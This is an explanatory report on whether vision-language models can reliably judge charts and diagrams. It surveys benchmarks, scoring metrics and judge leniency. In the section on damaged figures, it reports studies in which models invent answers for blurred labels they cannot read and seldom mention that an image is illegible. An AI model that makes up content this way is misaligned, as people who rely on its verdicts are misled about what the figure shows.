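# Can vision-language models reliably judge the correctness of diagrams and charts?

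## What does it mean to judge a diagram or chart, and how is a judge scored?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text (some papers call it a multimodal LLM, MLLM or LMM). People now use these models to check charts and diagrams, for example whether a plot matches its data, whether a circuit schematic connects the right components, or whether a student's flowchart follows the correct procedure. A model used this way is called a *judge*, and the chart or diagram it checks is the *artifact*. Many artifacts come from other AI systems, which can draw figures faster than people can look at them. Some developers also use the judge's verdict as a *reward signal*, the score that a model is trained to increase in reinforcement learning. Published studies mostly test models at least a generation older than those on sale in December 2026, so every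 result should be reported with its model and date.

Simpler automatic checks work poorly for judging diagrams and charts. Some compare the plotting code with a known good version, but different programs can draw the same chart, and a tiny change to the code can ruin one. Others compare whole images, so a single misplaced bar barely affects the result. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives these as reasons for using vision-language models instead, then asks whether the models can do the job.

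### How a model takes in an image

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. In the common design, the encoder cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Further layers combine information across the vectors, so that each also includes some information about its patch's surroundings. The language model receives the resulting *visual tokens* along with the tokens of the written question, and produces its answer one token at a time.

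Vision-language models differ in how much of an image each token covers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. Commercial models keep more detail. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels and recent models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image. An image of 3840 by 2160 pixels exceeds that limit, so it is first shrunk to 2576 by 1449. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its GPT-6 Astra keeps all but enormous images at full size by default.

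Small details matter when checking charts and diagrams. A wire that stops just short of a terminal may differ by two or three pixels from one that touches it, and that difference has to survive both the resizing of the image and its conversion into tokens. OpenAI still warns that its models may struggle with precise location and with graphs whose lines differ in colour or style (solid, dashed, dotted), and Anthropic still describes its models' coordinates and counts as approximate.

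### Reading, judging and reviewing

Suppose a bakery sold 40, 55, 35 and 60 cakes in the four quarters of a year, but its bar chart shows 53 for the third quarter because somebody transposed two digits. A *reading* question would be "What value does the chart show for the third quarter?" A model that answers 53 has read the chart correctly, but nothing in its answer indicates that the chart is wrong.

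*Judging* also requires a standard to compare the chart against. The judge receives the chart and the sales table and has to say whether they match. It must read all four bars, pair each with its row, and decide whether any gap is large enough to count as an error or small enough to attribute to imprecise reading. The table here is the *reference*, which is either a known correct version of the artifact or the data or text that the artifact should match.

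*Reviewing* is the least specified of the tasks. The model gets a figure and has to say whether anything is wrong with it. In *unprompted review*, nobody tells the model that there is a fault or where to look. It has to choose what to check, and it must not report faults in a good chart. A model can answer every reading question about the bakery chart correctly and still approve the chart in review because it never compared the third bar with anything.

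*VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov et al., 2026) builds these differences into a test of agents that repair charts. In the first track, the instruction describes the fault, such as a missing legend. In the second, every chart has at least one fault, but the instruction does not name it. The third mixes 300 correct charts with the 1,900 flawed ones, so the agent can no longer assume that something needs fixing. The gap between scores on the first two tracks shows how much performance drops when the agent has to find the fault itself, and the correct charts in the third show whether it alters charts that need no repair.

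### What a figure can get wrong

"Correct" covers several properties, and they differ in what a judge needs in order to decide them.

| Kind of correctness | Example of a fault | Can the image alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to data | A bar stands at 53 where the table has 35 | Only if the chart contradicts itself |
| Topology: what is connected to what, regardless of layout | A flowchart arrow leads to the wrong step | In part: a loose end shows, a plausible wrong link does not |
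| Compliance with a convention | A rectangle marks a decision where a diamond belongs | Yes, if the judge knows the convention |
| Agreement with surrounding text | The caption reports a fall and the line rises | No |
| Legibility | The legend hides some of the data | Yes |

The bakery chart belongs in the first row. A bar at 53 looks as plausible as a bar at 35, so a judge can't find the fault without the table. If the chart had also printed "35" above the bar, the label would contradict the height and the image would be enough. Several of the ten faults that Liu and colleagues inject also can't be detected from the image alone: an altered value, two series that display each other's data, and a series removed without a trace. A missing legend is visible in the image, as is one of the faults in ChartJudgeBench, where Wu and colleagues blank out a data series but keep its entry in the legend.

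Topology raises a different difficulty, because a correct diagram need not look like the reference. For *SketchJudge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,015 hand-drawn answers to 300 problems in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. Many of the problems allow several valid drawings, which may differ greatly in layout or orientation, while a wrong drawing may differ from the reference only by one reversed arrow or a swapped "Yes" and "No". A judge that relies on resemblance will therefore reject some correct drawings and accept some wrong ones, so they tell the model to compare structure and meaning and to ignore style.

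Judging legibility is partly a matter of taste. Five of the seven kinds of fault in ChartJudgeBench's paired charts concern appearance: colour, visual style, aspect ratio, the placing of components and overlapping text. The other two, missing data series and axes that cut off the data, account for 305 of the 1,003 pairs. A judge's average over all the pairs therefore mostly measures whether it agrees with the five expert annotators about bad design. The separate scores for each kind of fault are more useful to readers who care about wrong numbers.

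### The formats in which judges are tested

The simplest format is a *choice between two candidates*, in which the judge sees two charts and picks the better one. This suits a system that generates several versions and keeps the best, but it doesn't show whether the winner is any good, since the judge must choose even when both charts are faulty. When Wu and colleagues gave the same pairs to people and models, people could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", but the models had to pick one chart.

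With *accept or reject*, the judge rules on one artifact at a time. In one half of Wu and colleagues' test, it compares a reproduced chart with the original. In the other, it sees a chart before and after an edit, along with the edit instruction, and should accept only if the edit is right and nothing else has changed. A *numerical score*, say from 1 to 10, carries more information and is convenient as a reward signal, but someone still has to decide which score is good enough. A *rubric* breaks the verdict into specific questions or criteria that the judge works through one by one. Under Su and colleagues' rubric, for instance, a drawing must contain all the required elements, preserve the spatial, structural and logical relations between them, carry the right meaning for its field, and form a complete whole.

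Each format can come with or without a reference. Su and colleagues test both ways. When they withhold the reference drawing, the judge still has the wording of the problem but must work out what a right answer would look like, so the task tests knowledge of physics or geometry as well as visual perception. Without a reference of any kind, a judge looking at a chart of unfamiliar data can detect only the faults that are visible in the image. Some tests also supply the *source*, the machine-readable material behind the image, such as plotting code, a data table or a circuit's list of connections. The source can differ from the reference, as in VisAudit, where the plotting code contains the fault but the data table does not.

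### Counting the errors

Take 100 charts, of which 90 are correct and 10 flawed, and an invented judge that accepts or rejects each one.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charts | 81 | 9 (false alarms) | 90 |
| Flawed charts | 4 (false accepts) | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

A *false accept* is a flawed artifact that the judge passes, and a *false alarm* is a correct one that it rejects. Two rates follow:

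- Recall = correct charts accepted / all correct charts = 81/90 = 90%.
- Specificity = flawed charts rejected / all flawed charts = 6/10 = 60%.

A judge with high recall and low specificity is *lenient*, meaning that it tends to accept too much. Su and colleagues instead report the false-negative rate (1 − recall, here 10%) to measure over-strictness and the false-positive rate (1 − specificity, here 40%) to measure over-leniency. Some papers treat the flaw as the thing to detect, so their "recall" is the specificity defined above.

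*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right: (81 + 6)/100 = 87%. A judge that accepts every chart without looking would be right about the 90 correct charts and wrong about the 10 flawed ones, so its accuracy would be 90%, higher than that of the judge that caught six flawed charts. The F1 score, another common measure, has the same problem. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct charts accepted, FP the number of false accepts and FN the number of false alarms. The formula leaves out the flawed charts that the judge rightly rejected, and the judge that accepts everything scores 180/190, or 95%.

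*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between the judge and the true labels (or between two raters), and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side's accepts and rejects were shuffled at random across the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. For the judge that accepts everything, pₒ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the judge in the table, pₑ = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.41.

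A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of flawed and correct cases, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. The judge in the table, with 90% recall and 60% specificity, would have a kappa of 0.50 on a set that is half flawed, but about 0.09 on a set with one flaw in a hundred. They recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, which doesn't change with the mix. It is 75% for the judge in the table and 50% for the one that accepts everything. In one of their examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 text responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Their argument is persuasive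 where the true labels are known, but kappa is still useful for comparing a model with a person, since either may be wrong.

Test designers can also make accuracy less misleading by balancing the set. The accept-or-reject part of ChartJudgeBench has 319 charts to accept and 331 to reject, so a judge that accepts every chart scores about 49%. Even on a balanced set, a judge with 75% accuracy could be lenient or harsh, and you need recall and specificity to tell which.

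A judge's errors also distort the scores of whatever it judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the pass rate to expect when a share θ of the outputs is truly correct:

expected pass rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

If a chart generator improves from 50% correct to 90% correct, the judge from the table makes it appear to go from 65% to 85%, which is half the real gain. Solving the equation for θ removes this bias if people have labelled enough examples to estimate the two rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, it takes about 200 labelled examples to narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten percentage points.

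Other formats need other measures. For numerical scores, researchers often report the correlation with human ratings, which can be high even if the judge scores everything two points too high. Where the judge must name the faults, Su and colleagues compute an overlap for each drawing, which is twice the number of faults named correctly, divided by the number named plus the number present. They compute it only for flawed drawings that the judge has rejected, so false accepts do not lower the score. For repair, Liu and colleagues measure *recovery*, the share of damaged properties that the agent restores, and *preservation*, the share of sound properties that it leaves intact, with a penalty for unsupported additions. A third measure, the *correct-chart recognition rate*, is the share of initially correct charts that the agent leaves unchanged.

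### Showing each pair twice

Choices between two candidates are balanced by design, but a judge can still show *position bias*, a tendency to prefer the first or the second candidate whatever they show. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues present every pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the better chart both times. Random guessing then scores ½ × ½ = 25%. A judge that always chooses the first candidate is right once and wrong once on every pair, so it scores 0%. The older open model DeepSeek-VL scored almost 0%.

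The stricter rule separates judges that would score the same with a single showing. Suppose two judges each see the difference in 20% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, one guesses and the other always picks the first chart. With one showing per pair, and the better chart in first place half the time, both score 60%. With two showings, the guesser scores 40% and the other scores 20%. A score below 25% is therefore a sign of position bias and should not be read as "worse than guessing" in the ordinary sense. Scores from the two procedures also cannot be ranked together.

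*Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too hard for people to check directly. Models that judge charts and diagrams can contribute to it only if someone has measured how often they approve a flawed chart or diagram.

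## How well do current models read charts and diagrams?

A model that misreads a chart can't reliably judge whether the chart is correct. In late 2026, leading models correctly answer more than 90% of questions about the ordinary charts in research papers. On the specialised charts that engineers, doctors and traders use, the best models correctly answer about 70%. Models identify the parts of a diagram well but are less accurate about how the parts connect.

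### Familiar charts

The usual test of chart reading is CharXiv, a 2024 benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) built on 2,323 charts from research preprints. Some questions cover basic elements of a chart, and others require the model to combine several elements. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, lists a top score of 95.3%. Surge AI, a company in the same business, reports that several models exceed 80% on ChartMuseum, a 2025 benchmark that tests reasoning about real-world charts. It adds that many of the answers still marked wrong on such benchmarks appear to reflect errors in the answer keys. If so, a difference of two or three points near the top is weak evidence that one model reads charts better than another.

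The high scores may also be partly due to models having seen the public test questions in training. Mercor extended CharXiv with held-out questions, and four models that had scored between 92% and 95% on the original all fell to about 83%. The table compares these results with the same models' scores on Chartography, Surge AI's harder benchmark.

| Model | CharXiv, original | CharXiv, Mercor's extension | Chartography |
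|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | not listed | 86.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 29.6% |

The drop of 9 to 12 points could mean that the models had benefited from exposure to the original questions, or just that the new questions are harder. In either case, CharXiv no longer separates these models. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest of the four original CharXiv scores but by far the highest score on Chartography, while Muse Spark 1.1 leads on the CharXiv extension but comes last on Chartography.

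### Professional charts

Surge AI built Chartography from charts that people use at work, including survival curves from cancer trials, candlestick charts of share prices, contour maps, wind roses (circular charts of how often the wind blows from each direction), and Sankey diagrams (flow charts in which wider bands show larger flows). People who read these charts for a living wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them. Few questions can be answered by finding a printed label. The model may have to pick the right curve, estimate its height between two gridlines, take a second reading elsewhere, and then do a calculation.

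The experts also set an acceptable range for each answer. One question asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl. The answer is 100.5 cm, and anything from 100 to 101 cm counts as right. A contour map of wind speeds, however, may only be readable to within 140 to 150 miles per hour. A flat 5% tolerance would have made the growth chart's range ten times as wide and accepted answers that a paediatrician would call wrong.

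When Surge AI launched the benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%, and most others scored between 10% and 40%. By late November 2026, the leaderboard on Surge AI's *Chartography* page listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Earlier models from the Gemini and Claude families had scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 26.1% and Claude Opus 5 at 27.3%. Many studies of diagrams and of judging tested Gemini 3.1 Pro or older models, so their models could read far fewer of these charts than the current leaders can. Some recent models still score low, such as GPT-6 Luna at 29.1%, which matters to anyone who would use a lesser model to check figures in bulk.

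Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't appear on that leaderboard. Its score of 73.4% without tools comes from a comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5%. Anthropic's figures for two other models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, are one to two points below Surge AI's, so a lead of 0.9 points doesn't mean much. Reports also give Fable 5.2 a score of 91.6% when it can use tools, such as cropping the image and running code. Anthropic's page doesn't include that figure, and for methods it refers readers to the system card, the technical report published with a model. If the 91.6% is right, tools cut the model's errors from about 27% of the questions to about 8%. A later section examines tools along with other remedies.

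### How models misread them

Surge AI reports that, at launch, models overlooked thin, faint or overlapping features. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner flows beside it. In other cases, a model followed the right curve but misread its value, for instance by placing a peak two gridlines too low or assigning a location to the neighbouring contour band. Three-dimensional surface plots produced some of the lowest scores. No model followed the gridlines on the surface back to the axes, as a human reader does, and their answers scattered around the true value.

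The last kind of failure involves rules that the chart doesn't state. Engineers use a design chart to size the apron of loose rock, called riprap, that they lay where a pipe discharges water. One question gave a flow below the range plotted for the pipe's diameter. Standard practice is to take the lowest plotted value, but none of the models did this. Most extended the curve past its end, and one made up an unrelated formula.

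Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Models often chose the right curve and formula but misread one value, then carried the mistake through pages of otherwise sound calculation. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a judge's explanation, because a mostly correct argument is persuasive even when it rests on a misread value. Models that now score above 70% must have overcome some of these failures, but the leaderboard doesn't show which ones.

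Ravishankara (2026), in *PlotChain*, isolates the effect of small misreadings on engineering plots. The benchmark has 450 plots in 15 families, each drawn by a program from known values, so the correct answers are exact. Ravishankara ran four models in January 2026: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. A reading passed if it fell within a tolerance meant to match careful human plot reading. All four models read every current-voltage plot of a resistor correctly. Two families that show frequency along the horizontal axis went much worse:

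| Plot family | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor, current against voltage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency spectrum of a signal | 47% | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| Response of a bandpass filter | 23% | 15% | 13% | 7% |

A bandpass filter lets through a band of frequencies and weakens the rest. To find the width of the band, the reader locates the peak, finds the two points where the curve is 3 decibels below it, reads their frequencies on a logarithmic axis and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction magnifies reading errors. If the true crossings are at 900 and 1,100 hertz, the width is 200 hertz. A model that reads each crossing 2% too far from the centre gets 882 and 1,122 hertz, a width of 240 hertz, which is 20% too large. No model got every required value right on any of the 30 bandpass plots.

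The same effect appears across the whole benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 80.4% of the individual readings but got all the final answers right on only 72.0% of the plots. For GPT-4o the figures were 61.6% and 32.4%. The plots are synthetic and the models are old by now, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra reads charts, though the same effect would occur with any reader, human or machine, that makes some mistakes.

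### Diagrams

To read a diagram, a model has to work out how the parts are connected as well as read the labels. *STRUDEL* (Steinigen, Flek and Houben, 2026) tested 35 models on diagrams from eight domains, including molecular structures, musical notation, business processes and circuits (covered in their own section below). Language models wrote each diagram in a formal notation, and the images were drawn from it, so every image came with its source. The models were good at matching an image with a text but struggled to count and identify elements. Their performance varied widely when they had to translate the image back into the notation. Matching may be easier than counting because it requires only enough detail to rule out the other options, while a count is wrong if the model misses a single element.

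*Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with 12 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers collected 3,744 charts, geometric figures, solid shapes, graphs, chemical structures and circuits, all written in TikZ, a drawing language used in scientific papers. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 86.5% of the questions about these diagrams correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 68.8% correctly. When asked to write TikZ code that would reproduce each diagram, the general-purpose models had F1 scores between 31% and 57%. These scores fall with every element that is missing, wrong or extra compared with the original.

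GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were weakest on position. They scored between 62% and 71% on the type, text and colour of the elements, but only 8.0% and 9.2% on where they were placed. The criterion was fairly lenient, counting a position as correct if the two bounding boxes shared at least 30% of the total area they covered. A reproduction could also look like the original overall but contain the wrong elements.

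Bo and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak perception as well as weak coding, but one of their experiments suggests that coding accounts for a good part. When they gave six models a list of the objects in each diagram, the F1 scores changed by between −6.1 and +2.9 points. The list should have helped much more if the models had mainly failed to see the objects. The question-answering scores are therefore probably a better guide to how well these models read diagrams, though answering the questions requires less detail.

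In other studies, models had particular trouble with connections. *ERUnderstand* (2026) collects 2,960 entity-relationship diagrams, which show how the tables of a database relate to each other. Models' persistent failures include relationships among more than two entities, symbols whose meaning depends on the notation, and more complex diagrams. For *SciFigBench*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 40,670 questions about the figures that explain methods in research papers. As of October 2026, even strong models were still substantially limited in reading visual relations. Without any retraining, they improved on several tasks when the researchers added visual cues that showed explicitly which elements the arrows linked.

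### Information that does not reach the answer

A model might misread an arrow because the arrow's direction gets lost when the image becomes tokens. To test this, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*. They drew simple diagrams of five labelled shapes with arrows between them and asked about 11 properties. The table gives some of the results.

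| Question about the diagram | Qwen3-VL 8B | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the arrow between A and B? | 80.6% | 12.5% |
| Is there an arrow between A and B? | 81.2% | 50% |
| Which way does the arrow point? | 53.9% | 50% |
| Does a path of several arrows link A and B? | 55.9% | 50% |

The model could usually detect an arrow and name its colour, yet it did little better than a coin toss on direction. The researchers then trained *linear probes*. At each layer, and for each token, the model computes a vector called a *hidden state*. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to predict the right answer from one such vector:

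ŷ = argmax (Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples, and the prediction ŷ is the label with the highest score. The probe is too simple to work out an arrow's direction from raw pixels. If the probe predicts the direction better than chance, the hidden state must already contain information about it in a fairly accessible form.

The probes beat chance on direction, so at least some information about direction survives the conversion into tokens, but the model still answers wrongly. For most properties, the probes' accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the shapes, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant visual information there.

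This finding is limited because the probes only had to exceed chance, and on paths of several arrows they did so only slightly. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. To test that, Yoshida and colleagues overwrote the hidden states at the positions where the probes succeeded and, as a control, at random positions. For node shape, overwriting the probed positions in the middle and late layers of the vision encoder lowered accuracy by 47 to 56 points more than the control did, so the model had been using those states. For arrow direction, the difference was under two points. A larger difference was unlikely because the model's accuracy on direction was already close to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why the information about direction goes unused.

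On flowcharts with ordinary text labels, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 50.0% on direction, the score it would get by always giving the same answer. It is far smaller than the models that lead the Chartography leaderboard, so they may not fail at the same rate. Still, the study shows that a sharper image may not be enough to fix a misreading.

### Right answers without reading

Some correct answers do not come from the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models in mid-2024. They used four-option multiple-choice questions about generated diagrams with two to nine entities and random arrows between them. GPT-4o correctly identified which text label was present 99.2% of the time and which pair was connected 76.6% of the time. GPT-4V scored 97.8% and 61.6%.

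The models recognised relations better in real scientific diagrams than in generated ones, even though the real ones are more cluttered. Hou and colleagues suspected that the models were drawing on background knowledge, and several results support this. Accuracy on relations rose when the generated diagrams had meaningful content instead of random pairings. On real diagrams, the models did best on questions that drew on general knowledge, and their accuracy on relations fell as the number of entities grew. In case studies, the models reported relations that were not in the diagrams and tended to ignore arrows that contradicted what they had learned.

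Answering from background knowledge instead of reading the diagram is especially dangerous when a model is judging correctness. A model that has learned that foxes eat rabbits can answer a question about a food web without following the arrow between them. If the arrow is backwards, the model gives the same answer and misses the error.

*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests for such shortcuts in 15 open models, including members of the Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. It presents the content of each of a set of Wikipedia diagrams in three forms: the original image, a plain graph of the facts it conveys, and the same facts as sentences. Averaged over four kinds of question, the models got 85.0% right with the original, 83.2% with the graph and 91.0% with the sentences. They therefore made about two-fifths fewer errors with sentences than with the original image, which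 gives a rough idea of how much accuracy they lose by having to read an image.

Chi and colleagues looked for three shortcuts, and their evidence is much stronger for one than for the other two. Models scored two points higher on the original than on the cleaner graph, which they take as a sign that models remember images from training. But the graph consists entirely of labels and links, and models read links badly, so memory may not be the reason. The models also scored about five points lower on recognising entities than on tasks that sound harder, and Chi and colleagues infer that background knowledge helped with those tasks. The gap could equally reflect how difficult the particular questions were.

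In the more convincing test, Chi and colleagues replaced the diagram with a blank image. Guessing among four options should give about 25%, yet some models did nearly as well as they had with the diagram. The researchers call this the *Clever Hans shortcut*, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues, and estimate the effect at about 15%. In one example, Llama 3.2 90B had to name the colour of a television channel in a chart without seeing the chart. It reasoned that the channel would probably have a distinctive colour and correctly picked teal. Larger models relied on this shortcut somewhat less. Chi and colleagues did not test commercial models. Lucky guesses are also less likely on a benchmark such as Chartography, where a model must often give a number within a narrow range.

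### Damaged and misdescribed figures

Benchmarks mostly use clean images, but real figures arrive as scans, screenshots and low-resolution exports. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the one false statement about a chart, which is closer to checking than most reading questions are. On 100 clean charts, GPT-4o got 70 right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 88. Strong Gaussian blur cut these scores to 45, 54 and 54.

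The models rarely mentioned problems with the image. Under strong Gaussian blur, each model mentioned the problem or asked for a better copy in 11 to 16 cases out of 100. With coarse pixelation, GPT-4o's score fell to 55 and it never mentioned the problem. Covering labels and other important parts, up to 7% of the image, lowered scores by 10 to 12 points, and the models often answered from what remained visible without noting that part of the chart was missing. Not mentioning such problems is itself a failure for a model acting as a judge, because it should report faults such as illegible labels.

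Newer models that read charts about equally well can differ sharply in how often they make up a label they can't read. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 line, bar and pie charts from research papers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100 for describing the charts, and answered 78.4% and 81.0% of the reasoning questions. The researchers then blurred single labels that nobody could infer from the rest of the chart. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that it couldn't tell in 71% of cases. In one chart, GPT-5.2 gave the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

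False text did less harm to the two strongest models. When Oamen and colleagues inserted two or three false claims into the captions, the descriptions by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 91.3, about the same as with accurate captions. The small Phi-4 Multimodal almost always repeated the false claims. Other trials put a false premise into the question, such as that a bar's value was about 20 when it was 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted these best of the eight models. GPT-4o wrote the misleading questions and scored the answers. People reviewed the questions but checked only a sample of the scores for descriptions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on blurred labels.

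### From reading to judging

A reading score is an average over single questions, but a judge has to take many readings from the same figure. If a model reads each point on a chart correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all the points on a 20-point chart correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A judge that rejects a chart at any mismatch with the data table would therefore reject about one in three correct charts of this size. It could accept larger discrepancies, but then it would miss small errors in the data.

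The reading tests also specify tolerances. Chartography's experts set a range for every question, and Ravishankara fixed one for every value. A model judging a chart in ordinary use usually has to work out its own tolerance from the gridlines and the thickness of the curve.

Finally, nearly all these benchmarks use correct figures, so models can use prior knowledge and sensible guesses to help answer the questions. A correct food web, for example, matches what a model already knows about predators and prey. A high score can therefore come partly from expectation rather than reading. When a figure contains an error, expectation leads to the wrong answer, and a model will notice the error only if it reads what is drawn. Researchers therefore have to test judges on flawed figures as well.

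## Can models tell a correct chart from a flawed one?

In late 2025, the best model on the main chart-judging benchmark picked the better of two charts 95% of the time. When the same model had to accept or reject one chart at a time, it accepted 39% of the flawed ones. Models also often draw the wrong conclusion from charts that plot the right numbers in a misleading way. The models that detect misleading designs best also wrongly flag many sound charts.

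### Choosing the better of two charts

Wu and colleagues tested 26 models on a benchmark called ChartJudgeBench. Its first part consists of 1,003 pairs of charts that differ in a single fault. The researchers started with 809 plotting scripts. They took 494 from earlier benchmarks, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote the other 315 by reconstructing charts from computer science preprints. People checked the reconstructions. Gemini-3-Pro then rewrote the scripts to add one fault at a time, following separate instructions for each of the seven kinds of fault. To cut off some data, for instance, it had to find the highest value and end the vertical axis slightly below it. This produced 5,180 pairs. Five expert annotators removed those that were ambiguous or had more than one fault, leaving 1,003.

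The judge sees both charts, without the data or the original, and picks the one of higher quality. It has to be right in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. Six models scored above 50%:

| Model | All pairs | Missing data series | Axis that cuts off data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.0% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7% | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 68.9% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
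| Seed1.6-VL | 64.5% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 56.1% | 51.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.2% | 51.8% |

The other 20 models were all open, and some scored well below 25%. Overall scores can hide weakness on the faults that matter most for accuracy. Seed1.6-VL, a commercial model from ByteDance, chose correctly in 91.5% of the pairs that differed in colour but in only 44.7% of those where an axis cut off data. Qwen3-VL-32B had a similar gap, at 93.2% and 57.5%. A bad colour scheme affects the whole image, but a clipped chart can look tidy, and the judge has to notice that a bar or line runs into the top edge.

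Some models scored low partly because their answers contained no usable verdict. This was true of 10.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on the pairs, which either broke the required format or ran out of the space allowed, and of 61.8% for MiMo-VL-RL, a small open model. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a tenth of the answers being unusable can make the model fail up to a fifth of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be a considerably better judge than its score of 53.6% would imply.

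Gemini-3-Pro's score should also be treated with some caution, because the same model created the faults. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of biases in model judges, cites earlier findings that judges are influenced by how similar they are to the model whose work they assess. Gemini-3-Pro's advantage here is more likely to be that it introduced the sort of fault it can also recognise. A preference for its own work wouldn't help, since it wrote the flawed chart in every pair. The annotators removed unclear cases but couldn't add the faults that Gemini-3-Pro didn't produce.

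Another experiment suggests that the lead is at least partly real. Wu and colleagues had five of the models give feedback to an agent that revises its own charts, and measured how much the charts' average score changed over 100 tasks. Gemini-3-Pro's feedback raised the score by 7.3, compared with 2.2 for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Feedback from LLaVA-Critic-R1, which had judged only 7.8% of the pairs correctly, lowered it by 1.4. Across the five models, the pairwise scores and the changes in chart score correlate at 0.86, though with so few models, the best and the worst account for most of the correlation.

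### Accepting or rejecting one chart

The second part of ChartJudgeBench has 650 cases in which the judge must decide whether a single result is good enough. In 315 of them, a model such as Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-5.2 tried to reproduce a chart, and the judge compares the attempt with the original. The other 335 are chart edits. For some of these, the researchers had a model write several versions of the edited chart: one that followed the instruction, one that got a key detail wrong (such as an axis that ran to 10 instead of 100), and one that made the requested change but also an unrequested one, such as deleting the grid. The five experts labelled every case.

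Gemini-3-Pro did much worse here than on the pairs, with 79.1% accuracy on edits and 75.6% on reproductions. GPT-5.2 scored 79.1% and 74.3%, not far below its 79.7% on the pairs, but a judge that accepted every chart would score about 49% here. The table splits the results into recall (the share of correct charts accepted) and specificity (the share of flawed charts rejected).

| Model | Editing: recall | Editing: specificity | Reproduction: recall | Reproduction: specificity |
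|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.1% | 64.0% | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 69.6% | 64.7% | 83.7% |
| Seed1.6-VL | 65.6% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 54.6% | 61.5% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 35.7% | 72.1% | 56.1% |
| Average of all 26 | 81.7% | 41.8% | 74.7% | 50.3% |

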